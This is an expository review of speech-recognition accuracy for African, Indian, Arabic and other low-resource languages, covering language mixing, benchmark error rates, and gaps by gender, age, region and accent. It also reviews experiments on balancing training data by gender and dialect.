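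The phrase *Kunnafonidilaw ka cadeau* has two Bambara words and one French word. Two of the three words are in the most common language, so the CMI is 100 × (1 − 2/3), or 33.3. There is one switch point, at *cadeau*. In AfriSwitch, the phrase would score zero on both measures because the dataset's labels only separate English from everything else. This matters for languages such as Wolof, whose speakers often mix in French.

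CMI and the number of switch points can diverge a good deal. Five Akan words followed by five English ones have a CMI of 50 but only one switch point, while a ten-word Swahili sentence whose third, sixth and ninth words are English has a CMI of 30 and six switch points. The real clips differ in roughly the same way. Swahili clips average 10.3 switch points and a CMI of 25.7, and Akan clips average 2.9 and 28.2. Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that the Swahili speakers use short bursts of English and the Akan speakers alternate between longer stretches. Clip length exaggerates the contrast, though, because Swahili clips average about 22 seconds and Akan clips about 13. The Swahili clips have 3.6 times as many switches per clip but only 2.2 times as many per minute (29 against 13).

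### Five systems on AfriSwitch

The team tested five systems on 12 of the 16 languages. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for seven of those languages and the average for all 12.

| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Omnilingual 7B | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs | Sahara V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 24.58% | 51.99% | 45.11% | 51.80% | 50.35% |
| Afrikaans | 26.45% | 30.43% | 36.90% | 26.04% | 59.14% |
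| Swahili | 34.12% | 39.22% | 36.44% | 39.03% | 43.27% |
| Akan | 36.67% | 37.41% | 52.80% | 78.83% | 34.52% |
| Luganda | 43.87% | 85.33% | 95.97% | 90.73% | 89.95% |
| Yoruba | 45.54% | 70.27% | 77.26% | 74.62% | 89.66% |
| Zulu | 49.30% | 48.19% | 50.76% | 62.02% | 81.01% |
| Average of 12 | 35.93% | 51.46% | 55.05% | 56.48% | 59.90% |

Sahara V2.5 had the best average, at 35.93%, and no system got below 24% on any language. Afrikaans and Luganda have fewer than 400 clips each, so their figures are less certain.

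All three researchers work for Intron, the company that sells Sahara. Intron launched V2.5 in August 2026, the month in which the benchmark appeared, and promoted it mainly for its handling of mixed languages, as Gibson (2026), in *Intron brings natural African language mixing to voice AI*, reports. The company also developed the spelling rules that the scoring depends on, and has not released them. None of this means that the results are wrong. The recordings and transcripts are public, so an outside team could repeat the test with its own rules, and until one does it would be sensible to treat Sahara's lead with some caution. (Ashungafac and colleagues write that V2.5 was best on ten languages, but their own figures put it first on nine. Its predecessor won on Akan.)

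Every system would probably make more errors in practice than these rates suggest, because the team gave each one the main language of every clip. People running a telephone service often won't know which language the next caller will use.

Ashungafac and colleagues argue that training aimed at African speech matters more than a model's size or the number of languages it covers. Omnilingual supports over 1,600 languages but did worse than Sahara V2.5 on 11 of the 12. But Sahara V2 was also built for African speech, and it had the worst average. Intron cut that average by 24 points between the two versions but has not explained what it changed.

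The results also can't show how much harder speech is to transcribe when speakers mix languages. Every system did much worse than its published scores for the same languages without mixing, but those scores come from other recordings, often made in quieter conditions and sometimes scored without tone marks. A fairer comparison would use clips from the same videos in which nobody switches languages.

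### Missing words and unexpected spellings

Some of the most damaging errors barely affect the WER. In one 33-word Swahili clip, a speaker describing building work repeatedly uses the English phrase "plaster work". Omnilingual left it out every time, which raised the WER only modestly. Its transcript includes the details that some work is 90% finished and that the inside walls come next, but never mentions plaster. Sahara V2.5, Gemini and ElevenLabs all kept the phrase.

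Other errors are differences in spelling. When an Amharic speaker mentions Williams College, the human transcriber writes the name in Latin letters, while Gemini and Omnilingual write it in the Ethiopic script normally used for Amharic. Both systems recognised the name, but the scorer counted their spellings as errors.

In Nigerian Pidgin it is often unclear where English begins, because most of the vocabulary comes from English. One clip opens with *gats* ("have to"), which Gemini transcribed as "Gas" and Omnilingual as "guys". Omnilingual also transcribed a later phrase, *I dey do am* ("I am doing it"), as "are you doing", which turns a statement into a question, although Ashungafac and colleagues say every system got that phrase right.

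The team picked these examples by hand and did not count how often each kind of error occurs.

### English words and Yoruba words

Okocha and Grant tested eleven systems on 2,000 short clips of mixed English and Yoruba and counted errors by language and position. Speakers recorded the clips from prompts, so the study tests language mixing but not unplanned speech.

Besides WER, they calculated the share of English words and the share of Yoruba words that each system got wrong, as well as a switch-entry error rate, which is the share of words straight after a language switch that the system got wrong. One speaker says "mo love airports, but mo hate flying", where *mo* is Yoruba for "I". The system Parakeet transcribed this as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying". Only "flying" is right, so the WER is six errors over seven words, or 86%. Parakeet missed all three words that come straight after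 a switch ("love", the second *mo* and "hate"), so its switch-entry error rate is 100%.

Over all the clips, Parakeet had the lowest WER, with Kimi-Audio, a language model that takes audio as input, practically level:

| Measure | Parakeet | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| English words wrong | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Yoruba words wrong | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Words wrong straight after a switch | 68.9% | 66.8% |

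Kimi-Audio's two-point advantage after switches is statistically significant but small, and it does not show up in WER alone. Splitting the errors by language is far more informative. At a WER of 66%, the systems got about two-thirds of the English words right but almost none of the Yoruba ones. All eight systems that produced reasonably faithful transcripts showed this pattern, getting 33–46% of the English words wrong and at least 96.6% of the Yoruba ones. Ignoring tone marks and the dots under Yoruba letters hardly changed the WER of most systems, so they were not simply writing the right words with the wrong marks.

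Okocha and Grant also found that errors cluster where speakers switch into Yoruba. Systems got 95–100% of the words at those points wrong, but this is weak evidence that switching itself causes errors, because the systems missed nearly every Yoruba word wherever it came. Switching does seem to cause some extra errors in English, where words straight after a switch back from Yoruba had error rates of 40–53%, compared with 33–46% for English words in general.

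Current technology can do better on Yoruba than this near-total failure suggests. Parakeet is an English recogniser, and the researchers forced Whisper to write English in one of its two runs. Sahara V2.5 had a WER of 46% on AfriSwitch's Yoruba clips, which it could not have achieved without recognising many Yoruba words.

The other three systems, all language models that accept audio, had WERs above 100%. Qwen2-Audio copied part of its instructions into about a third of its transcripts. A more direct instruction almost stopped this and lowered its WER from 136% to 103% on 1,000 clips, so results for such models depend partly on how the tester words the instruction.

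### YouTube speech in Arabic and South-East Asian languages

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, tested up to 16 systems on YouTube speech from seven Arabic-speaking countries and in five South-East Asian languages, with 20 hours for each country or language. They preferred conversation to narration and chose videos less than a year old, which few models are likely to have trained on. They also ran many of the same systems on FLEURS, a widely used set of read sentences. The table gives the lowest WER any system achieved.

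| Language | Read sentences (FLEURS) | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.71% | 9.63% |
| Thai | 5.88% | 10.76% |
| Indonesian | 2.94% | 14.87% |
| Tagalog | 6.61% | 23.69% |
| Malay | 3.88% | 25.20% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.78% | 37.12% |

The best system often differs between the two columns, but individual systems also make more errors on YouTube than on the read sentences in FLEURS. Google's Chirp 3, for example, went from a 3.9% error rate to 29.0% in Malay. A system's score on read sentences also poorly predicts how much its error rate will rise. The Malay and Indonesian error rates are within a point of each other on FLEURS but ten points apart on YouTube.

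Results for Arabic varied widely by country. The lowest WER was 13.8% for Syrian speech, 16.6% for Saudi, 44.2% for Algerian and 51.3% for Moroccan. For the United Arab Emirates it was 26.3%, but that figure may be a mistake because it comes from GPT-4o Transcribe, which did poorly on every other kind of Arabic. Arabic has plenty of recorded speech, but much of it is formal or comes from a few countries, and a recogniser that does well on Saudi speech could still be nearly useless in Morocco.

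In curating GigaSpeechBench, Tu and colleagues left out largely unintelligible recordings, which is hard to avoid when someone has to write a reference transcript. Their annotators transcribed only speech in the target language and rejected segments that were mainly in another. If a Moroccan speaker uses a French phrase in an Arabic sentence, a system that transcribes it correctly may therefore have each French word counted as an error. This makes the benchmark a better test of noise and informal speech than of language mixing.

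Some of the systems also have newer versions. This test used Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Flash, whereas AfriSwitch used Gemini 3.6 and a September 2026 test on farmers' speech used Gemini 3.7 Flash. Newer models may well have lower error rates on these recordings, but nobody seems to have published those results.

### High confidence and poor transcripts in Fongbe

A model can do well on read speech but transcribe more varied recordings poorly. In *From Speech to Text Corpora*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of MMS for Fongbe, a tonal language with about 2.2 million speakers, mostly in Benin. Its WER on read speech was 9.48%, compared with 44.04% for a system from 2016. They then used it to transcribe 25 hours of YouTube videos, including language lessons, cultural programmes and music. Native speakers rated 50 of the transcripts from 0 (completely wrong)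 to 100 (perfect). The average was 36.5, and only a fifth reached 60, the level the team considered acceptable.

Ratings and error rates are on different scales, so one can't use them to calculate a drop in accuracy. Fifty clips is also a small sample, and some of the videos contain songs, which are hard to transcribe for reasons unrelated to everyday speech. However, the ratings were poor even though the team prioritized channels with clearer audio.

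Adjovi and colleagues conclude that 12 hours of curated speech are enough for a competitive model, but this holds only for the read-speech test. The model trained on 5.7 of those hours, and the rest, from the same corpus, were used for validation and testing.

Hausa transcripts from a different model, a small Whisper model fine-tuned by a Nigerian government centre, averaged 57.4. The team attributes Fongbe's lower ratings largely to wrong tone marks. That is plausible, but Hausa and Fongbe were also tested with different models and videos, which could have affected the ratings.

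The Fongbe model also had a higher average confidence score than the Hausa model (0.84 against 0.73), even though its transcripts were worse. A service that relied on such scores to catch bad transcripts would miss many of them.

### What services have published

Hardly any services publish error rates for their users' speech. The best evidence comes from FarmerChat, the non-profit Digital Green's app for answering farmers' questions. Many farmers ask by voice on cheap phones, often near a tractor or a television, or with a relative helping them use the app.

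Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, tested up to ten systems on 10,934 of these recordings from 2024 and early 2025. The lowest WER was 16.2% for Hindi, 33.2% for Telugu and 35.1% for Odia. Google's system was the most accurate in Hindi and Telugu, but its WER in Odia was 70.7%, so a service that chose its recogniser on Hindi results alone could work very badly for Odia users.

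In September 2026, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, tested four systems, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 2,673 FarmerChat clips in the same languages:

| Clips | WER across the four systems |
|---|---|
| All | 36.5–43.9% |
| One speaker | 31.6–37.3% |
| Several speakers | 50.8–82.5% |

These figures don't mean that recognisers got worse, because the clips and systems differ. The newer study also counts only the farmer's own words as correct, so a system that accurately transcribes a relative's speech is marked wrong for every word. About a fifth of the clips have more than one speaker. Common Voice reviewers would reject a clip if a bystander said distinct words, so its test sets leave out one of this service's hardest problems. When Singh and colleagues used software to pick out the farmer's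 voice before transcription, the WER on these clips fell to 43–48%.

The errors often affect important words. In Hindi, systems repeatedly transcribed *davā* ("medicine" or "pesticide") as *dāvā* ("claim"), *khād* ("fertiliser") as *khādya* ("food") and *bīj* ("seed") as *bīch* ("between"). FarmerChat passes the transcript to a language model as if the farmer had typed it, so a farmer may get a fluent answer to a question they didn't ask.

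Most questions still come through in the transcripts, however. On a separate set of Hindi recordings, a language model compared one system's transcripts with human ones and judged that the farmer's point came through in 83% of the quieter recordings and 78% of the noisiest. It judged the point completely lost in 6% and 10%, respectively. Human reviewers have not confirmed these judgements, and no one has measured how often transcription errors lead to farmers getting wrong advice. In a small pilot, cleaning up noisy recordings improved the transcripts but did not change which answers a judge preferred, because the transcripts of the hardest clips were wrong with or without the cleaning.

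Other services have published even less. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* describes KasaHealth, a live voice app about sexual and reproductive health in three Ghanaian languages. Fine-tuning lowered the WER for one of them, Ewe, from 109.3% to 64.8%. Fifty community members tried the app, and 92% said they would recommend it. This is encouraging but doesn't measure accuracy, since people can like an app that misses many of their words, especially if they have no alternative in their language.

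The health organisation Audere field-tested a WhatsApp chatbot with English speakers in South Africa and found that switches into Zulu caused the most transcription errors. Gibson reports this as part of Intron's product news and gives no error rate. *Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026) reports warnings from South African researchers and vendors that imported voice agents misread local accents and languages, though local vendors have an interest in saying so. For call centres, the closest available result is Intron's statement that a lender's automated agents recovered more than 1.2 million naira in overdue loans in a week, which does not measure transcription accuracy. No call centre working in a low-resource language appears to have published a word error rate for its own calls.

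Larger benchmarks have not filled this gap. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 models on 39 African languages, but used recordings from six existing public datasets. Some services also could not easily calculate a word error rate (WER). According to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), teams working on farm advice in Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, but had no standard spelling to score the transcripts against.

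## Does accuracy differ by gender, age and region?

A single error rate for a language can hide large differences in accuracy between its speakers. Audits of languages other than English have found the widest gaps between regions, largely because people in different regions speak different languages. Gender gaps are smaller, and accuracy is higher for women in some tests and for men in others. There is little evidence on age because few tests outside English and Chinese include children or old people.

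### Voice of India

The main audit of this kind is *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 speech recognisers on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation from 36,691 speakers of 15 languages. The team works at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and at Josh Talks, an online platform with millions of users across India. Josh Talks recruited speakers from its own community, paid them, and paired them to talk about assigned everyday topics. Many used cheap smartphones and unstable connections.

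The team grouped districts into 139 clusters by geography and dialect, and gave each cluster a share of the recordings to match its share of the population in the 2011 census. Within those shares, the team favoured clips with rare words. The scoring accepts alternative spellings because many words in Indian languages, especially those borrowed from English, have several accepted forms. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that was also one of the systems tested, drafted the lists of valid alternatives. Systems are not penalised for leaving out hesitations or half-words.

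The table gives the WER of four of the systems in six of the languages.

| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Indic Conformer | Omnilingual 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 15.7% | 19.9% | 43.1% |
| Malayalam | 18.9% | 21.7% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9% | 18.4% | 35.4% | 31.4% |
| Maithili | 24.8% | 25.6% | 24.7% | 48.2% |

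Sound quality mattered more than the speaker's gender, age or income. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the recordings to 23.4% on the poorest quarter. Amazon's recogniser did worse on short clips, with an error rate of 18.7% on those under two seconds and 10.5% on those over five. Speaking rate had a smaller effect. Indic Conformer's error rate was 24.8% at moderate speeds and about 27.5% for both slow and very fast speech. Bhogale and colleagues list the recording device among the factors they analysed but give no error rates by device.

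The benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest speech. The team discarded clips with low DNSMOS quality scores and used two language identifiers to remove mislabelled audio, so people with strong second-language accents may be less common in the benchmark than among India's phone users.

### Region

In *Voice of India*, district error rates averaged over four models range from about 4% in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Most Hindi-belt districts are below 10%, and big cities also tend to have low error rates.

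Language probably accounts for most of this. All four systems in the table make three to four times as many errors in Malayalam, the main language of Kerala, as in Hindi. The remaining difference could partly be chance, because some districts have few speakers. The 320 Kannada speakers, for example, come from 36 districts, about nine per district. With 675 districts in all, some of the highest and lowest results are bound to be due to chance.

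One comparison holds the language constant. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region, had error rates of 55–65%, whereas the best systems averaged 17–18% for Chhattisgarhi as a whole. This gap would matter if confirmed, because migrants may well phone their families often. But the benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers in 67 districts, so the number in Tamil Nadu must be small.

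Differences within Spanish are much narrower. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, compared YouTube's automatic captions for seven Latin American dialects. The WER ranged from 16% for Puerto Rican women to 24% for Argentinian speakers. This eight-point gap is a rough estimate of the effect of dialect, because the recordings also differ in other ways. Volunteers recorded the Argentinian speech in Argentina but the Puerto Rican speech in New York, San Francisco and London, while the Mexican speech comes from a separate collection of TEDx talks. Most of the speech was scripted, and the gap might well be larger in everyday conversation.

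### Men and women

Bhogale and colleagues report a "3.1 to 4.3 percent gap" in favour of women in every kind of system, but they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative difference. Sarvam Audio's average WER over the 15 languages is 13.9%. Around that average, a gap of four percentage points would give men about a third more errors than women (roughly 16% against 12%), while a relative gap of 4% would be about half a point. The second reading seems more likely, since the team calls the differences small.

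Other audits have found gaps in both directions. The broadest, *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024), tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T in 19 languages on three datasets. It measured relative gaps and averaged the results over a thousand samples, each with equal numbers of recordings from each gender.

Whether the models recognised women or men more accurately depended on the language, the dataset and the model. On average, both models recognised women better on two of the three datasets, FLEURS and VoxPopuli. The gaps were widest on the read sentences of Common Voice, where the models did much better on women in some languages and much better on men in others. Gaps were smaller on VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches. Attanasio and colleagues class these speeches as spontaneous, but politicians are practised speakers, which may narrow the gap. *Gender Representation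 in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) found that a recogniser did worse on women overall, but that this difference could disappear for people used to speaking in the media.

The 2024 audit also looked for causes of the gender gaps in accuracy. Men and women usually differed in pitch, loudness and speaking rate, but these differences seldom corresponded to the gaps, and neither did the words they used. However, the results were more favourable to women in languages where a speaker's gender was easier to identify from the model's internal activity, and nobody has explained why.

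SeamlessM4T's error rate in Catalan was 53% higher for people who chose "other" as their gender than for men. That figure comes from eight recordings, and Attanasio and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory.

A gender gap can also depend heavily on the model's training data. Pratap and colleagues tested two models on the same recordings of Fula, a West African language. The model trained on Bible readings had a CER of 29.0% for women and 26.2% for men. The model trained on FLEURS had lower error rates for both, at 21.4% for women and 11.0% for men, but a far larger relative gap. The size of the Fula gap is uncertain because the test had only 107 recordings of women, perhaps from just a few speakers, but the change between models is too large to ignore. In Khmer, both models did better on women.

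Results for newer systems are also mixed. *AHELM* (2025) tested language models that accept audio. On FLEURS, most showed no significant gender difference, and the few that did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more accurate for women. On English audiobooks, several Gemini models and GPT-4o mini Transcribe were more accurate for men. *AHELM* ran many comparisons with a lenient significance threshold, so a few of these results are probably due to chance. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that nine newer models answered spoken questions about equally well whether the speaker's voice was male or female, but both voices were synthetic.

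The same English speech recognisers can show almost no gender gap on one dataset and a large one on another. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports almost equal error rates for men and women on Common Voice, but on Fair-speech the newest group of models made 1.5 to 2.4 times as many errors on men as on women. The paper suggests that Fair-speech's controlled prompts expose differences between voices that Common Voice's varied sentences hide. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* questions whether the gap is that large, because other studies have found nothing close to a twofold difference. It attributes some of Fair-speech's group differences to the dataset having too few speakers.

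For African languages, the clearest recent gender gap is lower accuracy for women. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested systems that transcribe individual sounds instead of words, which avoids problems with spelling. On WAXAL, the Google-led African collection, one system's error rate was 6.7 points higher for women than for men. This was the only significant gender difference in four datasets. A team starting on a new language can't tell in advance whether its recogniser will be less accurate for women or men, so it needs a test set with enough speakers of each gender.

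### Patients and clinicians in an Indian hospital

Gender and schooling can overlap with a speaker's role in the conversation, as they do in medical interviews. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on 162 recordings from a psychiatric and neurological hospital whose patients are mostly poor. The speakers were 110 patients and 7 doctors or therapists, who spoke Kannada, Hindi or Indian English. Staff recorded the interviews on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms.

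| System | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam (Saarika 2.5) | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3n | 40.2% | 48.1% | 90.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| Omnilingual 7B | 58.6% | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |
| Vaani Whisper | – | 43.6% | 75.4% |
| IndicWhisper | – | 70.3% | 97.1% |

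Google's recogniser left out most of the words in Kannada, with deletions of about 84%. Gemini did far better than the rest, but comparing groups of speakers requires a time for every word, which Gemini did not supply. The team therefore used Sarvam, the most accurate system that did:

| Speakers | Hindi | English | Kannada | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 56.2% | 47.2% | 72.1% | 56.8% |
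| Clinicians | 45.4% | 44.4% | 62.6% | 50.5% |
| Women | 56.2% | 44.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Men | 46.5% | 47.3% | 59.8% | 51.0% |

Patients had higher error rates than clinicians in all three languages. Clinicians tend to ask questions in full sentences with predictable medical phrasing, while patients give short or broken answers, mix languages, use local words and may be further from the phone. But part of the gap may come from the method. In Hindi, both groups have higher error rates than the 39.0% for whole transcripts, so splitting the transcripts by speaker seems to have added errors. A misplaced split raises the error rate of a three-word answer more than that of a long question.

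The gender figures are less reliable. Recognition was slightly worse for men overall, but about ten points worse for women in Hindi. Yet in the breakdown of Hindi speakers by gender and role, women had lower error rates than men among both patients (55.0% against 62.4%) and clinicians (45.2% against 56.7%). Any weighted average of these figures would give women the lower error rate, which contradicts the overall Hindi result. The team reports that Whisper-based models also did worse on women in Hindi, so the gap may be real, but the table can't establish it. The study included only seven clinicians in all, so comparisons between male and female clinicians rely on very few people.

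The error rate was 43.2% for patients without a university degree and 37.6% for graduates. This gap would be easy to miss in datasets recorded mainly by students.

The errors could matter a lot in a medical record. In one interview, a doctor asks the patient to rate how important something is from 0 to 10, and the patient answers "umm 10". If the recogniser drops those two words, the record has a question with no answer. A missing "no" could be worse, because the next clinician might read the doctor's question as a description of the patient.

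In psychiatry, how a patient talks is also evidence. People often speak slowly when depressed and fast during mania, and some people with schizophrenia invent words. A recogniser that replaces an invented word with an ordinary one removes a symptom from the record. Words that nobody said could make a clear speaker look confused. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues report many such insertions from Sarvam, although their breakdown of its errors adds up to more than the total. They measured word errors, not harm to patients. A doctor who checks the transcript the same day would probably catch the worst mistakes, but someone reading it a year later could not.

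### Children and older people

Children's voices are higher than adults', and their pronunciation and rhythm are less steady. The best evidence on children's speech in a low-resource language comes from *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara* (Dembele, Diarra and colleagues, 2026), by RobotsMali, the laboratory behind the two large Bambara datasets. The team recorded 60 children aged 9 to 18 in the Bamako area reading aloud from 22 books, and tested its models on 11 other children reading 11 other books.

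A model trained on about 130 hours of earlier Bambara datasets had a WER of 42% on the test set, and fine-tuning on the children's recordings cut this to 22%. For children under 10, WER fell from 56% to 29%, a similar relative reduction to that for the other speakers, but this group still had the highest error rate. The test set has only 93 utterances from children under 10, compared with 527 from those aged 10 to 15, and the 93 could come from just one or two children.

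The study has no adults reading the same books, so it can't measure how much harder children's speech is to recognise than adults'. A model that appears to be the same one had a WER of 49% on a man reading Mali's constitution, which is worse than its score on the children. The simple sentences in the children's books evidently offset a lot of the difficulty of recognising their speech.

These errors matter because the recogniser is part of an app that assesses reading. If the app counts the recogniser's mistakes as the child's, a nine-year-old who reads perfectly could have more than a quarter of the words marked wrong. Teachers and children liked the app in classroom trials, and evaluators judged it fit for continued use in nine out of ten trials. However, all the children in the trials were at least 10.

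*Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models* (Zee, Zee and Søgaard, 2024) often found large differences in accuracy between adolescent boys and girls, perhaps because boys' voices are breaking. It also found that larger models were more accurate overall but had wider gaps between their best- and worst-served groups.

There seems to be no audit of accuracy for elderly speakers of a low-resource language. Tu and colleagues recorded separate test sets for children and older adults, but only in English and Chinese. *Back to Basics* (2026) covers the same two languages because good recordings are scarce in others. It treats the problem as physical, since ageing can make a voice quieter, breathier, hoarser or shakier, and speech slower. To isolate these effects, its compilers chose older speakers whose voices showed them clearly. They also tried to exclude speakers with strong dialects,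 although an older user in a village may well have both an aged voice and a strong dialect.

Recognition accuracy is uneven even in well-resourced languages such as Dutch. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) used speech from older Dutch people talking to a health chatbot to test both general recognisers and ones fine-tuned on older speakers. They still found high error rates on some inputs.

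*Voice of India* comes closest to providing evidence from smaller languages. Error rates were lower for speakers aged 46 and over than for those aged 18 to 22, possibly because younger people mix in more English or talk faster. But the older group starts at 46 and probably includes few frail 80-year-olds, since participants had to join an online platform and pass its screening. The quality filter may also have removed some hoarse or quiet voices. The result is a reason not to assume that error rates rise steadily with age, but it doesn't show how accurate these systems are for very old speakers.

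### Does balanced training data produce equal accuracy?

If accuracy gaps came mainly from unequal amounts of training data, quotas would remove them. Several experiments have tested this by changing the mix of speakers while keeping the total amount of data roughly fixed.

*Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021) trained English recognisers from scratch on audiobooks, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the training material. In that order, word error rates were 10.9%, 11.0% and 9.6% for women and 8.3%, 9.1% and 8.3% for men. The rates were lower for men even when women read most of the material, but the difference was statistically significant only in the 30% condition.

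The choice of individual readers also affected accuracy. Two more training sets had an even gender split but different readers, and the models trained on them had error rates of 9.3% and 7.7%. That difference of 1.7 points is as large as the usual gap between men and women. Leaving out one gender had a bigger effect. A model trained only on men had a word error rate of 14.7% for women and 9.1% for men.

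ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, fine-tuned a small Whisper model on eleven mixes of audiobook recordings, from no women to only women. Some of the results were:

| Share of women in training data | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
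| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the best balance is around 60–70% women, but their figures don't really support such a precise answer. Going from 70% to 80% women made the model two points worse for women themselves, which is hard to explain as an effect of gender. Much of the variation is probably noise, because the team reports one result per mix, on 33 test speakers, and the 2021 study found that swapping individuals alone can change the error rate by nearly two points.

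Fine-tuning on men alone (the 0% row) cut women's error rate by more than three points and almost closed the gap. Whisper's original training data already included many women, so adapting the model to audiobooks mattered more than adding female voices. Most projects for low-resource languages also fine-tune pretrained models, so an exact gender quota may matter less to them than to teams training a model from scratch.

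Pretraining helps much less when a dialect is missing from the fine-tuning data. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the pretrained model XLS-R on Irish, which has three main dialects and no spoken standard. They started with equal amounts of data from each dialect, then added or removed one at a time. The table gives the WER for speakers of each dialect.

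| Training data | Hours | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balanced set | 53.5 | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Small set + 30 hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| Small set + 30 hours of Munster | 83.5 | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Large balanced set | 143.5 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |
| Large set without Ulster | 97.9 | 46.1% | 28.0% | 22.8% |
| Large set without Connacht | 96.7 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 24.3% |
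| Large set without Munster | 97.2 | 29.2% | 29.2% | 35.8% |

Equal hours of speech from each dialect did not produce equal accuracy. With both balanced sets, the error rate was highest for Ulster speakers, about six points above the rate for Munster speakers. Removing a dialect's recordings raised the error rate by 20 points for Ulster speakers and 16 for Munster speakers, but only 7 for Connacht speakers, because Connacht Irish lies between the other two dialects and its speakers benefit from recordings of both. An hour of Ulster speech therefore helps Ulster speakers more than an hour of Connacht speech helps Connacht speakers. Lonergan and colleagues suggest collecting unequal amounts, starting with more from Ulster. Adding 30 hours of Ulster speech narrowed the gap with Munster from 6.7 to 5.2 points and gave the lowest overall error rate of the three additions they tried.

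There seems to be no similar experiment on the age mix in a low-resource language, but the Bambara reading study tested adding more children's voices. Its first training set had 1.6 hours of children reading, with no text repeated. Adding 45.6 hours of other children reading the same texts lowered the better model's WER only from 23% to 22%. A quota for children would do little if they all read the same few texts.

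These results support setting a minimum for each group more than giving every group an equal share. Having no speakers from a group can greatly reduce accuracy for that group, but once it is present, its exact percentage seems to matter less than how many different people it includes, what they say and how much their speech differs from everyone else's. A project could record some speakers from every group, measure the error rates, and spend the rest of its budget on whichever group is furthest behind. However, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues argue in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All* that gaps come from the combination of model, data and task, so a mix that evens out accuracy on audiobooks may not do so on the telephone.

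## How large are the gaps between accents, and are they closing?

Accent gaps in English are large, and newer speech recognisers have not reliably narrowed them. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 and found average gaps of 9 to 26 percentage points between a standard accent and the one the systems handled worst. Nobody seems to have tracked accent gaps over time in a low-resource language. The Irish dialect experiment and the regional gaps in India, for example, each show only a single point in time.

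### Why most accent audits concern English

An accent audit needs recordings of people with different accents, a label for each accent, and standard speakers to compare them with. Such recordings are scarce even in English. Metzger and colleagues considered 39 collections and could use four. Many of the rest had no accent labels or no first-language speakers, and some had too many unintelligible recordings.

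Datasets for low-resource languages rarely meet these conditions. WAXAL, for example, has no dialect labels, and Irish has no spoken standard to compare other accents with.

English audits are still relevant to these languages because recognisers tend to do worse on pronunciations, words and constructions that are rare in their training data. Jimenez and Kern list results for an Arabic recogniser whose accuracy ranged from 67% for speakers from Ghardaia, in the Algerian desert, to 100% for speakers from Jijel, on the coast.

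However, the size of the gaps in English is not a reliable guide to their size in a low-resource language such as Bambara. Recent systems transcribe standard American English almost perfectly, so the gap between its speakers and another group nearly equals the other group's error rate. A Bambara recogniser might get a third of the words wrong even for the speakers it handles best, and the gap between them and other speakers could be larger or smaller than in English. In addition, most speakers in the English audits learned English as a second language. A Bambara helpline would also get calls from second-language speakers, but many other callers would have grown up speaking Bambara with a regional accent.

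### Two early audits

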